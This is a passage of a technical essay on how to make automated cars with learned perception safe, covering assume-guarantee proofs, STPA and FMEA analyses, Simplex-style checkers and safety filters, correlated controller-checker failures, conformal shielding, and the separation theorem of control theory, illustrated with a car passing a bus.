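⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ‖ M₂, P⟩.

P is the safety property, M₁ is the controller together with the physical vehicle, and M₂ is the camera together with the perception network. The first bracket means that M₁ satisfies P in any system where the assumption A holds. The second means that M₂ satisfies A without any assumptions. If both are true, the combined system M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies P.

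Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the rule to an aeroplane that steers itself along a taxiway by camera, where P is that the plane stays on the taxiway. They first checked the controller with perfect perception, to find any errors in the controller. Their algorithm then computed A, so engineers did not have to guess it. The algorithm starts from every way the plane could leave the taxiway, works backwards to the last point where a different position estimate could have prevented this, and rules out the estimate that was made. The result, called the weakest assumption, contains every sequence of perception outputs that keeps the plane safe. An engineer could install any perception network whose outputs stay within it. The assumptions were small enough for people to understand, even for a network with many possible outputs.

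This also partly answers the complaint from Tesla and Wayve that training perception separately treats all mistakes alike. The weakest assumption identifies the mistakes that would endanger the vehicle, and Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using it to derive requirements for training and testing the network.

The method fails at the second half of the rule, which requires a proof that the perception network satisfies A. Engineers would need a mathematical description of the camera, the light and every scene the camera might face, and a way to analyse a network with perhaps millions of parameters. Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a proof infeasible and suggest installing a monitor that checks whether the network's outputs satisfy A while the plane moves.

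Checking assumption A means comparing the plane's estimated position with its actual one, which the plane does not know and needs the network to estimate. A second version of the monitor therefore uses only the estimates. It must reject every sequence of estimates that could accompany an accident, so it also rejects some harmless ones. The researchers used the network's observed error rates to calculate how often its outputs would violate the assumption.

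The monitor would help much less in the bus example. A taxiing plane's position depends largely on its own steering, so a sequence of estimates reveals a good deal about where it can be, but a pedestrian may appear whatever the car does. The network could always have missed someone when it reports "nobody in view", so a monitor that receives only these reports would have to reject them at any useful driving speed. It needs another source of information, such as a different sensor.

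### "Detect every pedestrian"

The proof is missing because there is no complete specification to verify against. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers can fully specify what a component should do and then verify that it does so. The developers of a pedestrian detector instead have a collection of labelled images, which is always incomplete and may contain few of the most dangerous cases because these are rare.

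More labels would not solve the whole problem, because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. A specification would have to cover a child in a costume and someone carrying a mattress. Salay and colleagues say the task may be "inherently unspecifiable", since people understand such categories partly through examples. They take this as a reason to use machine learning for perception and to relax the demand for a complete specification.

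Engineers can still use partial specifications. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets the software discard taller detections. Such a rule removes false alarms but doesn't help find a person the network has missed, which is the failure that matters at the bus.

The perception team can therefore promise only a success rate. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, show how to combine such promises. They write about robots and software agents that a language model directs, but the arithmetic is general. Let G₁, G₂ and G₃ be the events that three modules keep their promises, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Then

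P(G₁ and G₂ and G₃) ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) − (1 − p₃).

If perception, the planner and the brakes each meet their specifications in 99.9 percent of encounters with a blocked view, all three do so in at least 99.7 percent of them. This bound holds whether or not their failures are independent, which is useful because engineers rarely know if they are.

Three failures in a thousand are too many. For the formula to guarantee at most one failure in a million encounters, each module could fail in only about one in three million. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a team would need roughly nine million representative encounters without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues list two other unsolved problems: how to estimate the probabilities when successive observations are not independent, and how to keep those estimates valid once conditions change.

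Assume-guarantee reasoning therefore cannot prove that a car with learned perception is safe, but it does give engineers a specification for what perception should deliver. They can then count the network's misses on millions of recorded scenes without driving the car. A network that maps camera images directly to a trajectory has no intermediate output to test in this way.

### Accidents in which every part works

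Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection to dividing a system up. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every component met its specification. The danger comes from how the components interact, so an analyst who checks each one separately for failures will not find it.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs had most likely jolted the touchdown sensors as they unfolded, and that the software had treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The sensors and the software had both worked as their designers intended, but nobody had programmed the software to ignore touchdown signals from that stage of the descent.

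The same thing can happen in an automated car. Suppose the planner takes the car's position from its cameras and the steering controller takes it from satellite navigation. Both sources meet their accuracy specifications but differ by 30 centimetres. The planner draws a path with just enough room to pass a bus, and the controller steers the car 30 centimetres too close to it, even though both modules pass their own tests. Franco and Gershenson (2026) claim in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that software agents built on language models can similarly be provably safe alone but unsafe in a group.

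Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They then look for reasons why a controller might make one of these errors even when no component has failed, such as an incorrect model of what it controls.

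At the bus, accelerating is dangerous while the view is blocked, but the planner might still command it because perception has sent an empty list of pedestrians. The list can be empty either because nobody is there or because the cameras' view is blocked, and the planner cannot distinguish the two cases. The remedy is to add the blocked part of the view to the interface, as in the requirements for the bus above.

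Advocates of modular designs can reply that this example supports them. Anyone who reads the object list's specification can notice that an empty list could mean either an empty road or an unseen one. A network trained as a whole might confuse the two in the same way, but nobody could discover this by reading a specification. STPA also needs controllers and feedback that an analyst can identify. Pitale and colleagues consider one STPA-style analysis of advanced AI to be poorly suited to finding failures inside an opaque model.

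The reply is convincing for interactions that pass through a declared interface, but modules also affect one another through shared power supplies, the movement of the car, and unwritten assumptions. The number of possible pairs to check also grows quickly, from 10 for five modules to 190 for twenty. Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to analyse the whole system as well as its parts. It is a weak reason to merge the parts, because the same interactions would remain and be harder to see. The standards now partly reflect her view, and ISO/PAS 8800 includes an STPA example in an annex.

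### Finding a fault and repairing it

After a modular car nearly hits a pedestrian, engineers can check its records in order to see whether the pedestrian was visible in the camera image, whether the object list included him, whether his predicted path crossed the car's, and whether the planner slowed down. The first check that fails usually shows which team has to fix the problem. This works less well for the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which each team can show that its module met its specification.

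With an end-to-end network, engineers see the image, the trajectory and any extra outputs they trained the network to give. They usually repair it by adding examples of the failure and retraining. This is risky because, as Salay and colleagues explain, training may settle on different parameters each time, even with the same data, and slightly different data can change the network's internal structure arbitrarily. A part that seemed to recognise pedestrians before the repair may no longer exist afterwards, so engineers can't safely reuse what they had concluded about it.

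A network's average score can rise after retraining even if the network now fails on scenes it used to handle. Suppose it handles 9,500 of 10,000 recorded scenes correctly before retraining and 9,600 after. It may have gained 100 scenes and lost none, or gained 300 and lost 200. Engineers can compare the two versions scene by scene, but they will find only the losses that their recordings cover.

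If the engineers of a modular car change only the planner's speed rule, perception gives exactly the same output as before on every recorded scene, so they can look for new errors in the planner alone. The effects of replacing the detector are harder to isolate, because a learned detector is as unstable under retraining as any other network. Its interface limits which signals can change, but the new detector may miss different people from the old one. If the planner's engineers tuned their software to the old detector's mistakes, even a better detector can make the car worse.

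Salay and colleagues argue from how training works that retraining a driving network can break something that used to work, but they do not measure how often this happens. Modules are therefore plausibly easier to repair, and engineers at Tesla have acknowledged part of this advantage, but its size is unknown.

### Fault analysis for a foundation-model driver

*HySAFE-AI* attempts to apply traditional safety analysis to an integrated driver. Nvidia engineers assembled the driver's design on paper from two published systems, GenAD and Wayve's GAIA-2. The design is based on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data. An encoder compresses the camera images into an internal code, further networks refine this code and predict how the scene will develop, and a small planner turns the result into a series of points for the car to follow.

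The engineers started from two established methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst asks how each component could fail and traces the consequences. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Pitale and colleagues give three reasons why these methods fit foundation models badly. First, a conventional part either works or fails in a recognisable way, while errors in a network's internal representations vary by degree. Second, analysts can trace cause and effect between conventional parts, but not among a network's millions of interacting parameters. Third, the methods assume stable behaviour, but a network's behaviour depends on its preceding inputs and its surroundings. An ordinary fault tree would represent the entire network as a single box.

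They first required enough information about the network's architecture to identify its main blocks, such as the encoder and the planner. They then mapped standard FMEA terms to failures typical of AI. For instance, "incorrect value" now covers a hallucination, such as a phantom pedestrian on a motorway, and "missing value" covers a road user too new to appear in the training data, such as an e-scooter. They also replaced the single box in the fault tree with separate paths for errors in the internal code and in predicted motion.

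FMEA ranks failures by a risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D.

S stands for severity, O for how often the failure occurs and D for how hard it is to detect, each on a scale from 1 to 10. For mispredicted movements of other road users, the engineers chose 9, 7 and 4, whose product is 252. They then added several safeguards. One monitor checks for unfamiliar or uncertain situations, a second component rejects trajectories that break physical limits or rules, and a third picks the plan with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks. With these safeguards, the number for mispredicted movements fell to 63.

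The large estimated reduction comes from expert judgement, not measurements. For all eight failures they scored, the engineers left severity and frequency unchanged and lowered the detection score to 1, the best possible value. In one case this is hard to justify, because the safeguard is a training method that prepares the network to run at lower numerical precision. Such training might make the error rarer, but it would not make it easier to notice. The engineers also acknowledge that the added components take computing time, which could delay the car's response.

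The exercise shows how much structure a safety analyst needs. The engineers could analyse an end-to-end driver only after dividing it into blocks, and they reduced its estimated risk by adding more blocks with defined tasks. Their list, which they do not present as complete, has no entry for a pedestrian hidden by a bus. To add one, an analyst would need to know which block stores the information that part of the road is out of sight, and a network trained as a whole may have no such block.

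Pitale and colleagues also describe a compromise, a jointly trained network with identifiable modules, which Ullrich and colleagues call "modular end-to-end". If such a network passes an object list to its planner, engineers can again test detection separately and check whether the error behind a near miss arose before or after the list. However, joint training can change both sides of the interface at once, so engineers need to recheck both after each retraining. The planner may also rely on a learned signal instead of the list. Engineers can test for this by deleting a pedestrian from the list in simulation and seeing whether the car still brakes.

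## The case for an integrated controller with an independent checker

Engineers can test whether a jointly trained planner uses its object list, but the network could still propose a dangerous path in a scene they never tested. Supporters of a checker let the network drive and try to prove properties of a second component that can overrule it.

The complex controller proposes an action. A monitor predicts the state the car would be in after that action and tests whether that state belongs to a safe set, the states from which a fallback can still prevent an accident. If the test fails, the fallback takes over, usually by braking.

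### Simplex

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed Simplex, the best-known version, for factories and weapons systems whose owners were afraid to install new software. Many of these systems ran identical copies of a program on several computers and used the majority's output. Because the copies were identical, they shared every design error. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) points out that upgrading a minority of the copies changes nothing, while a faulty upgrade to the majority brings the system down.

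Simplex pairs two different programs instead. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program they cannot verify and a slow one they have proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final output is correct whatever the fast program does.

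Driving commands are harder to check because no simple test shows that a command is correct. Sha solves this by testing the state that the command would lead to. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable, and accepts all others, even if they look odd.

At the bus, a car travelling at 6 metres per second needs 6 metres to stop, given the braking figures from the previous section. Suppose the car is 6.5 metres from the corner, the monitor runs ten times a second, and the network proposes to hold the car's speed. The car could still stop in time, but a tenth of a second later it would be 5.9 metres from the corner and could not. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal, without needing any information about why the network made it, and the fallback stops the car with half a metre to spare.

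Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example from practice. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could fly it stably.

The guarantee holds only if engineers verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have assumed possible. Sha and colleagues also assumed in 1995 that the controller can observe the state of whatever it controls. This is reasonable for an aircraft's speed and attitude, but not for a pedestrian hidden behind a bus.

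### Filters that adjust a command

Simplex switches from one controller to another. Later methods change the proposed command only as much as safety requires. One of them uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The closer the car is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not approach at all. If the car starts inside the safe set and some available action always satisfies the condition, it never leaves.

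For a car at distance x from the corner of the bus, with speed v and brakes that act at once at 6 metres per second squared, a suitable function is h = x − v²/12, the distance left over after a full stop. The condition then limits the acceleration u to

u ≤ 6γh/v − 6.

With γ equal to 1 per second and a speed of 6 metres per second, a car 10 metres away may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. At 6 metres away it must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, and at 3 metres away it must brake at the full 6. This guarantee depends on the model of the brakes. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 4.5 metres to stop from 3 metres away, and overshoots the corner by 1.5 metres.

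A predictive safety filter looks further ahead. At every step it searches for a sequence of future actions whose first action is as close as possible to the network's proposal. Every predicted state must stay within the safety limits, and the last must lie in a region where a known backup controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. Once the filter has found one such plan, it can always form another at the next step by taking the rest of the old plan and adding the backup controller's action at the end. This property, called recursive feasibility, holds if the model is accurate or if its errors stay within a bound the design allows for.

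A filter must be able to reject a command outright. A simulation in *A Hybrid End-to-End and Modular Control Architecture Toward Safe Vehicle Lateral Control* (Tatari, 2026) illustrates why. It used a simpler substitute for a filter, averaging the steering commands of a learned policy and a conventional predictive controller, with about 92 percent of the weight on the learned policy. The average followed the lane almost as accurately as the learned policy alone, with a typical error of 1.71 centimetres against 1.67. But Tatari reports that averaging cannot prevent a failure when the learned policy steers hard in the wrong direction. If the learned policy outputs the maximum of 0.4 radians to the left and the conventional controller outputs 0.4 to the right, the car still steers about 0.34 to the left.

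### How four companies describe their designs

Waymo, GM, Nvidia and Mobileye all argue for adding some structure around a large network. They describe designs, but none reports how often its cars would fail with and without that structure.

Waymo calls its validation layer a "hard backstop" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This design departs from Sha's principle that the trusted part should be simple enough to verify. A learned checker may recognise dangers that no programmer thought to list, but engineers have to measure how often it misses one, and Waymo doesn't give that rate. It also doesn't say whether the layer has its own perception.

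*Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes GM's design, in which guardrails test trajectories against physics, drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, considers guardrails around a pure end-to-end network insufficient because engineers would still find the network hard to inspect and validate. GM therefore adds decoders that turn the network's internal representation into readable objects and maps, which both the trajectory generator and the guardrails can use. This helps engineers find faults but makes the guardrails less independent. If the shared encoder misses a pedestrian, the proposed trajectory and the test of it can both fail to account for that pedestrian.

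At a conference in September, Nvidia's product director Matt Cragun described a system in which a conventional software stack and a reasoning model run in parallel and each produce a trajectory (Nikkei Business, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで*, 2026). An arbitration layer evaluates both trajectories in real time and selects one. Nvidia distils the car's reasoning model, which has about 2 billion parameters, from a version with 34 billion. This arrangement always provides an alternative to the learned trajectory, but it helps only if at least one of the two is safe and the arbitration layer can identify which. A consultant from PwC said at the same conference that most development now combines rules with end-to-end AI.

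In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), of the driving-system supplier Mobileye, divide a learned system's error into bias and variance. Bias arises when the design is too restricted to represent reality, and variance arises when the system fits its training data but fails on new cases. They argue that an object list adds some bias because it leaves things out, but reduces variance, so each part needs far less data. Combining several subsystems reduces variance further. An end-to-end network has to achieve the same reduction mainly with more data.

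Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the effort with 1,000 kinds of rare failure, each with a one in a billion chance of occurring in an hour of driving. Together these cause one failure per million hours. To reach Mobileye's target of one per 10 million hours, engineers must eliminate 900 of them. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would have about one failure a day at first, and they conclude that the work would take around three years. Their own assumptions imply more than six, because failures become less frequent as engineers fix each kind. They admit that nobody knows how rare failures are distributed. Their argument gives a reason to expect that achieving safety through data alone will be slow, but it doesn't show that any particular checker works.

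### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose a network proposes an unsafe action once every 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in 100 such proposals. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the proposal, an unsafe action gets through once every 10 million miles.

Now suppose that a tenth of the unsafe proposals have a cause that also disables the checker, such as a pedestrian whom both fail to detect. If c is this shared fraction and m is the checker's miss rate for the rest, the fraction that gets through is

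c + (1 − c) × m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.

The rate is now about one in 917,000 miles, nearly eleven times as high. Cutting the checker's miss rate for the other proposals from one in 100 to one in 1,000 would improve the overall rate only to about one in 990,000 miles. The shared fraction has to be about 1 percent or less to keep the overall rate within twice the independent rate.

Showing this takes a lot of driving. If the checker caught 300 unsafe proposals in a row, a team could claim with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent. At one unsafe proposal per 100,000 miles, collecting 300 would take 30 million miles. Simulation can produce them faster, but it exposes only the shared blind spots that the simulator's builders knew about or happened to reproduce.

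Giving the two components to separate teams may not make their failures independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The programs were individually quite reliable, and six never failed, but at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in a few. This was far more than independent failures would produce, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption with high confidence.

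Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult for everyone. Perception networks probably share this problem. A person in dark clothing on an unlit road is hard for any camera-based detector to see, whoever trained it. The experiment used student programs from the 1980s, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often two modern networks fail together. But it does show that a company cannot infer that two systems fail independently from the fact that they have separate teams and separate code, and has to measure how often they fail together.

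Sha's answer to correlated errors is to rely less on diversity. Foo's presentation of his work, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, explains that dividing a budget among different versions can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core matters more than how diverse the versions are. Other industries require physical separation. Canadian nuclear regulation requires a plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. A nuclear safety system can often act on a few direct measurements, such as temperature and pressure, whereas a driving checker has to interpret a street.

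### Four fault-tolerant designs compared

Choosing the number of control computers involves a similar trade-off. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) reports that designs with one are more reliable, but designs with several withstand common-cause failures better because the computers can differ.

*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares whole architectures for a car that drives itself on motorways without human supervision. It models them as stochastic activity networks, in which components fail at random times and rules determine whether each combination of failures leaves the car able to keep driving, safely stopped or in an unsafe state.

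Three of the four designs have a checker. In the channel-wise design, one monitor tests the trajectories of both the main driving system and the fallback against its own model of the surroundings. The layer-wise design has separate monitors for the main system and the fallback. In AD-EYE, a monitor with simplified perception sets limits for the main system, but nothing checks the fallback's trajectory. In the fourth design, triple modular redundancy, three differently programmed systems each do the whole driving task, and a voter chooses a trajectory on which at least two roughly agree.

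Drago and colleagues assumed that each complex component fails once in 100,000 hours and each simple one, such as a voter, once in a million. In their baseline, 12.5 percent of complex component failures had a common cause, and 30 percent of failed components gave wrong outputs while the rest gave none. If no component could produce an acceptable trajectory, the car performed a stored emergency manoeuvre, which succeeded 85 percent of the time. For the voting design, they also assumed that healthy systems disagreed once in 10,000, 100,000 or a million hours.

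Over the 35,000 hours examined, the layer-wise design was the safest overall, followed by the channel-wise design. The voting design kept the car running longest, as long as disagreements were not too frequent. In the very long run, however, once every simulated car had either stopped or ended in an unsafe state, AD-EYE was the most likely to have stopped safely, with the channel-wise design just behind. The layer-wise design did about as badly as the voting design with rare disagreements. A layer-wise car can continue after its fallback fails, leaving it unprotected against a later failure, whereas a channel-wise car begins an emergency stop after any single failure.

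The model includes no repairs, so its long-run results describe cars that aren't serviced after a fault. Its results for shorter periods are probably more relevant to a fleet that returns to a depot. Drago and colleagues have not validated any of the results against real vehicles, and they agreed on the failure rates with an industry working group because there were no established data. All four designs already have redundancy, so the comparison doesn't show how much safer a checker would make a car without it.

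When the researchers varied the share of failures with a common cause, the proportion of cars that ended safely barely changed. This appears to contradict the arithmetic above, but it concerns a different kind of failure. Common causes in their model break components, which may then stop sending output, and this often makes the car stop. The elevenfold increase concerns a controller and a checker that both appear to work normally and approve the same dangerous path. The model does not include cases where every working component fails to detect a pedestrian.

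### When neither component knows about the pedestrian

A checker can test a trajectory only against the surroundings described in its input. If it receives the main network's object list, it can catch a planner that steers into a listed object or takes a bend too fast, but it can't protect against a missed detection. When the list omits a pedestrian, a trajectory that hits him passes every test of physics, traffic law and safety margin.

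The remedy for missing a person in plain view is a second source of information. The checker might have its own lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and a simple program that rejects any path through a solid object without trying to identify it. This avoids the main network's difficulty in recognising a person carrying a mattress. Dirt or heavy rain can still affect both systems if their sensors are in the same place.

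The bus hides the person behind it from every sensor on the car, so adding more sensors to the car does not help. The checker can apply a rule for blocked views, such as Wang and colleagues' limit on acceleration, but it needs data on which areas are hidden. If that data comes from the main network, and the network wrongly marks a hidden area as visible, both components again fail together.

A third approach has the checker account for how often perception errs. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the perception network outputs a set of possible states instead of one. Engineers first run the network on labelled images that were not in its training data. They use its errors to decide how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. This procedure is called conformal prediction.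 The checker permits an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. At the bus, if the set contains both "nobody there" and "pedestrian", the car may not accelerate, even though "nobody there" is more likely.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated version of the taxiing problem from the previous section, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aeroplane. They collected 5,500 camera images and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. They compared the method with an ordinary shield, which used only the network's single best guess. The sets generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but they also left the robot "stuck" more often, because no action was acceptable in every listed state. At 95 percent confidence this was uncommon, and the robot completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At higher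 confidence the sets grew, and the robot got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the word "shield" suggests. For a robot that always perceives its state correctly and never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that

P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ,

where λ is the risk that the shield tolerates for each action. The strictest value in their experiment was 0.1. Over 30 steps this gives a bound of 96 percent, which promises almost nothing. A bound of 1 percent would require λ to be about 0.0003. For a robot with imperfect perception they leave such a guarantee to future work.

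The 95 percent figure holds only if the images in operation statistically resemble the calibration images, but the shield changes the robot's actions and therefore what its camera sees. The figure is also an average over all images, so if pedestrians are present in fewer than 1 percent of scenes, sets that omit every pedestrian can still be right 99 percent of the time. Engineers would have to calibrate separately on scenes with pedestrians, and in the bus example they would need to know who had been standing behind the bus.

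### The cost of false vetoes

An unnecessary veto can be dangerous, since a driver behind may not expect the car to brake. A checker that rejects more is therefore not always safer on the road, even though it could satisfy every rule about collisions by never letting the car move. In the comparison by Drago and colleagues, voting with frequent disagreements was the least safe design over the period they examined, because the disagreements kept triggering the emergency manoeuvre, which sometimes failed.

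Very small error rates matter because the checker runs so often. If it tests ten trajectories a second, it makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe trajectory in a million, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours, or every 830 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. If one in 10,000 of these false rejections causes a collision, they add one collision per 8.3 million miles, slightly more often than the one dangerous action per 10 million miles that the independent checker let through. The car is still much safer than without the checker, but false rejections now cause more than half of the remaining danger.

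Engineers can reduce false vetoes by having the car brake only after several rejections in a row. Each additional test takes a tenth of a second, during which a car at 6 metres per second moves 0.6 metres closer to the bus.

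## When estimation and control can be designed separately

A checker that waits for another reading before it brakes gets a better estimate but has less distance left to stop. Control theorists have proved that this tradeoff never arises in one class of problems. For those problems, engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller separately, connect them, and get the best system possible with the available sensors.

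### The separation theorem

In this class the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), and the cost is quadratic, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. Engineers call it the linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, problem. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, writes it as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w,  y = Cx + v.

Here x is the state, u the command and y the measurement. A describes how the system moves by itself, B how it responds to commands, and C what the sensors measure. The random terms w and v are disturbances and sensor errors. The cost is the expected total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time, where engineers choose the weights Q and R.

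If the controller knew the state exactly, its best command would be u = −Kx, with a gain K that depends on A, B, Q and R. It has only measurements, so the Kalman-Bucy filter, which Baltieri and Buckley used in their modular controller, computes an estimate x̂:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂).

The first two terms are the filter's prediction, and the last is its correction from the latest measurement. The gain L depends on A, C and the sizes of the two kinds of noise. Subtracting the filter's equation from the system's gives the estimation error e = x − x̂:

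de/dt = (A − LC)e + w − Lv.

The command u cancels out, so no command can make the estimate better or worse. If the controller moves a car 10 centimetres to the right, the filter moves its estimate by the same 10 centimetres, and the gap between the car's position and the estimate does not change.

Lee uses this to prove that separate design loses nothing. The expected cost equals a fixed amount plus the average of a squared term, which for a single state variable is proportional to R(u + Kx)². The controller cannot make this zero because it does not know x. But if one writes x as x̂ + e and averages over the states that the measurements leave possible, the result is

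E[R(u + Kx)²] = R(u + Kx̂)² + RK²Σ,

where Σ is the variance of the estimation error. Commands cannot change Σ, so the best the controller can do is set the first term to zero with

u = −Kx̂.

This property is called certainty equivalence. The controller treats the estimate as if it were the true state and ignores how uncertain it is.

Suppose a car is trying to stay in the centre of its lane. Let x be its distance from the centre, u its commanded sideways speed, and W and V the strengths of the disturbances and the camera noise. The best long-run gains are K = √(Q/R) for the controller and L = √(W/V) for the filter. With Q = 1 and R = 4, K is 0.5, so a car that estimates it is 20 centimetres too far left moves right at 10 centimetres per second. With W = 0.01 and V = 0.0025, L is 2 and the typical estimation error is 7 centimetres. A worse camera, with V = 0.01, lowers L to 1 and raises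 the typical error to 10 centimetres, but K stays at 0.5. Changing the camera therefore requires retuning only the filter, which is the independence that advocates of modular designs want.

Stability can be checked separately in the same way. The combined system is stable if the controller would be stable with perfect measurements and the filter's errors shrink to zero on their own.

Georgiou and Lindquist (2011) point out in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* that early authors often assumed, without proof, that Σ does not depend on the controller. A nonlinear controller makes the measurements non-Gaussian, so a proof must show that the controller cannot extract extra information from them. This problem does not arise in the usual discrete-time version, or when the controller acts on slightly delayed data, so it matters little for a digital computer in a car. Georgiou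 and Lindquist also prove a version for non-Gaussian noise that can jump suddenly, if the estimator computes the true conditional mean of the state instead of the Kalman estimate. The result therefore depends more on the linear model and quadratic cost than on Gaussian noise.

### Where vehicles break the assumptions

A car's dynamics are not linear. Its sideways speed is its forward speed times the sine of its heading angle, which is nearly linear on a straight road but not in a tight turn. *Intrinsic Separation Principles* (Houska, 2023) notes that separation still holds as a first approximation when the noise is small and certain regularity conditions are met, so engineers can often design the estimator and controller separately anyway. However, to stabilise some nonlinear systems, a controller must account for how its actions affect later measurements.

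The theorem also doesn't cover limits on the state or the command. Suppose a car must stay at least half a metre from a row of parked cars and has a typical estimation error of 10 centimetres. A controller that trusts the estimate and aims for exactly half a metre will be too close half the time. To be too close only once in a thousand times, it has to aim for about 81 centimetres. A worse camera therefore changes the controller's target as well as the filter, so the planner needs to know the uncertainty. The theorem also assumes a quadratic cost, which doesn't fit a collision. The best single guess was inadequate in the bus example, where an 8 percent chance of a pedestrian was enough to justify braking.

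Next, the filter can subtract the effect of a command only if it knows B, the response to that command. On a wet road a car may not know how well its brakes grip. Suppose it commands a deceleration u and gets bu, where b is about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared blur the result. After one braking action the variance of b is

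1 / (1/0.3² + u²/0.5²).

Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared reduces the standard deviation only to 0.26, while firm braking at 4 reduces it to 0.12. Driving without braking provides no information about the brakes, which is why some drivers test them on an icy road before they need them.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the sensors are equally good wherever the system goes. A camera captures less in the dark and at long range, and a parked van can block its view.

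### The dual effect

In the early 1960s, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the general problem, which he called dual control. The controller of an uncertain system has to steer the system and also probe it to improve later commands.

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse examined when probing has no value. They defined a command as having a dual effect of second order if it changes the covariance of the later estimation error (the matrix version of Σ). For linear systems with quadratic costs, they stated that certainty equivalence holds if and only if commands have no such effect.

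In 2023 Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel showed that half of this result was wrong. They found a flaw in the proof that certainty equivalence rules out a dual effect, and gave a counterexample in which the best controller treats its estimate as the truth even though its commands change the error covariance. They also gave a weaker condition that is enough for separate design. A dual effect can be harmless, for example, when the extra information arrives after the last decision and so cannot improve it. Engineers who find that driving affects sensing therefore still have to check whether the extra information would change what the car does.

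Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, state their condition in terms of how the command is chosen at each step. The best command minimises the immediate cost plus the expected future cost. They divide the future cost into one part that leaves the certainty-equivalent command optimal and another that can shift the optimum away from it. Their analysis covers a system with a single state variable.

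### A better viewpoint

*State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) changes only one assumption of the LQG problem, making the strength of the sensor noise depend on the system's state. The dynamics stay linear and the noise stays Gaussian.

If P is the variance of the predicted state and N the variance of the sensor noise, a measurement is expected to supply

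I = ½ ln(1 + P/N)

units of information, called nats. Let P be 1, and let the car choose between moving to x = 0 and moving to x = 2. If N is 1 everywhere, both actions give ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats, and information offers no reason to prefer either.

Now let the noise variance N be 1 + x², evaluated at the system's expected position. If the command moves the system to x = 0, the measurement still gives 0.35 nats. At x = 2, the noise variance is 5 and the measurement gives ½ ln 1.2, or 0.09 nats. The variance after the measurement is 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.83 at x = 2, so the command changes the quality of the estimate. Corva's example starts from a variance of 2 and gives 0.55 and 0.17 nats.

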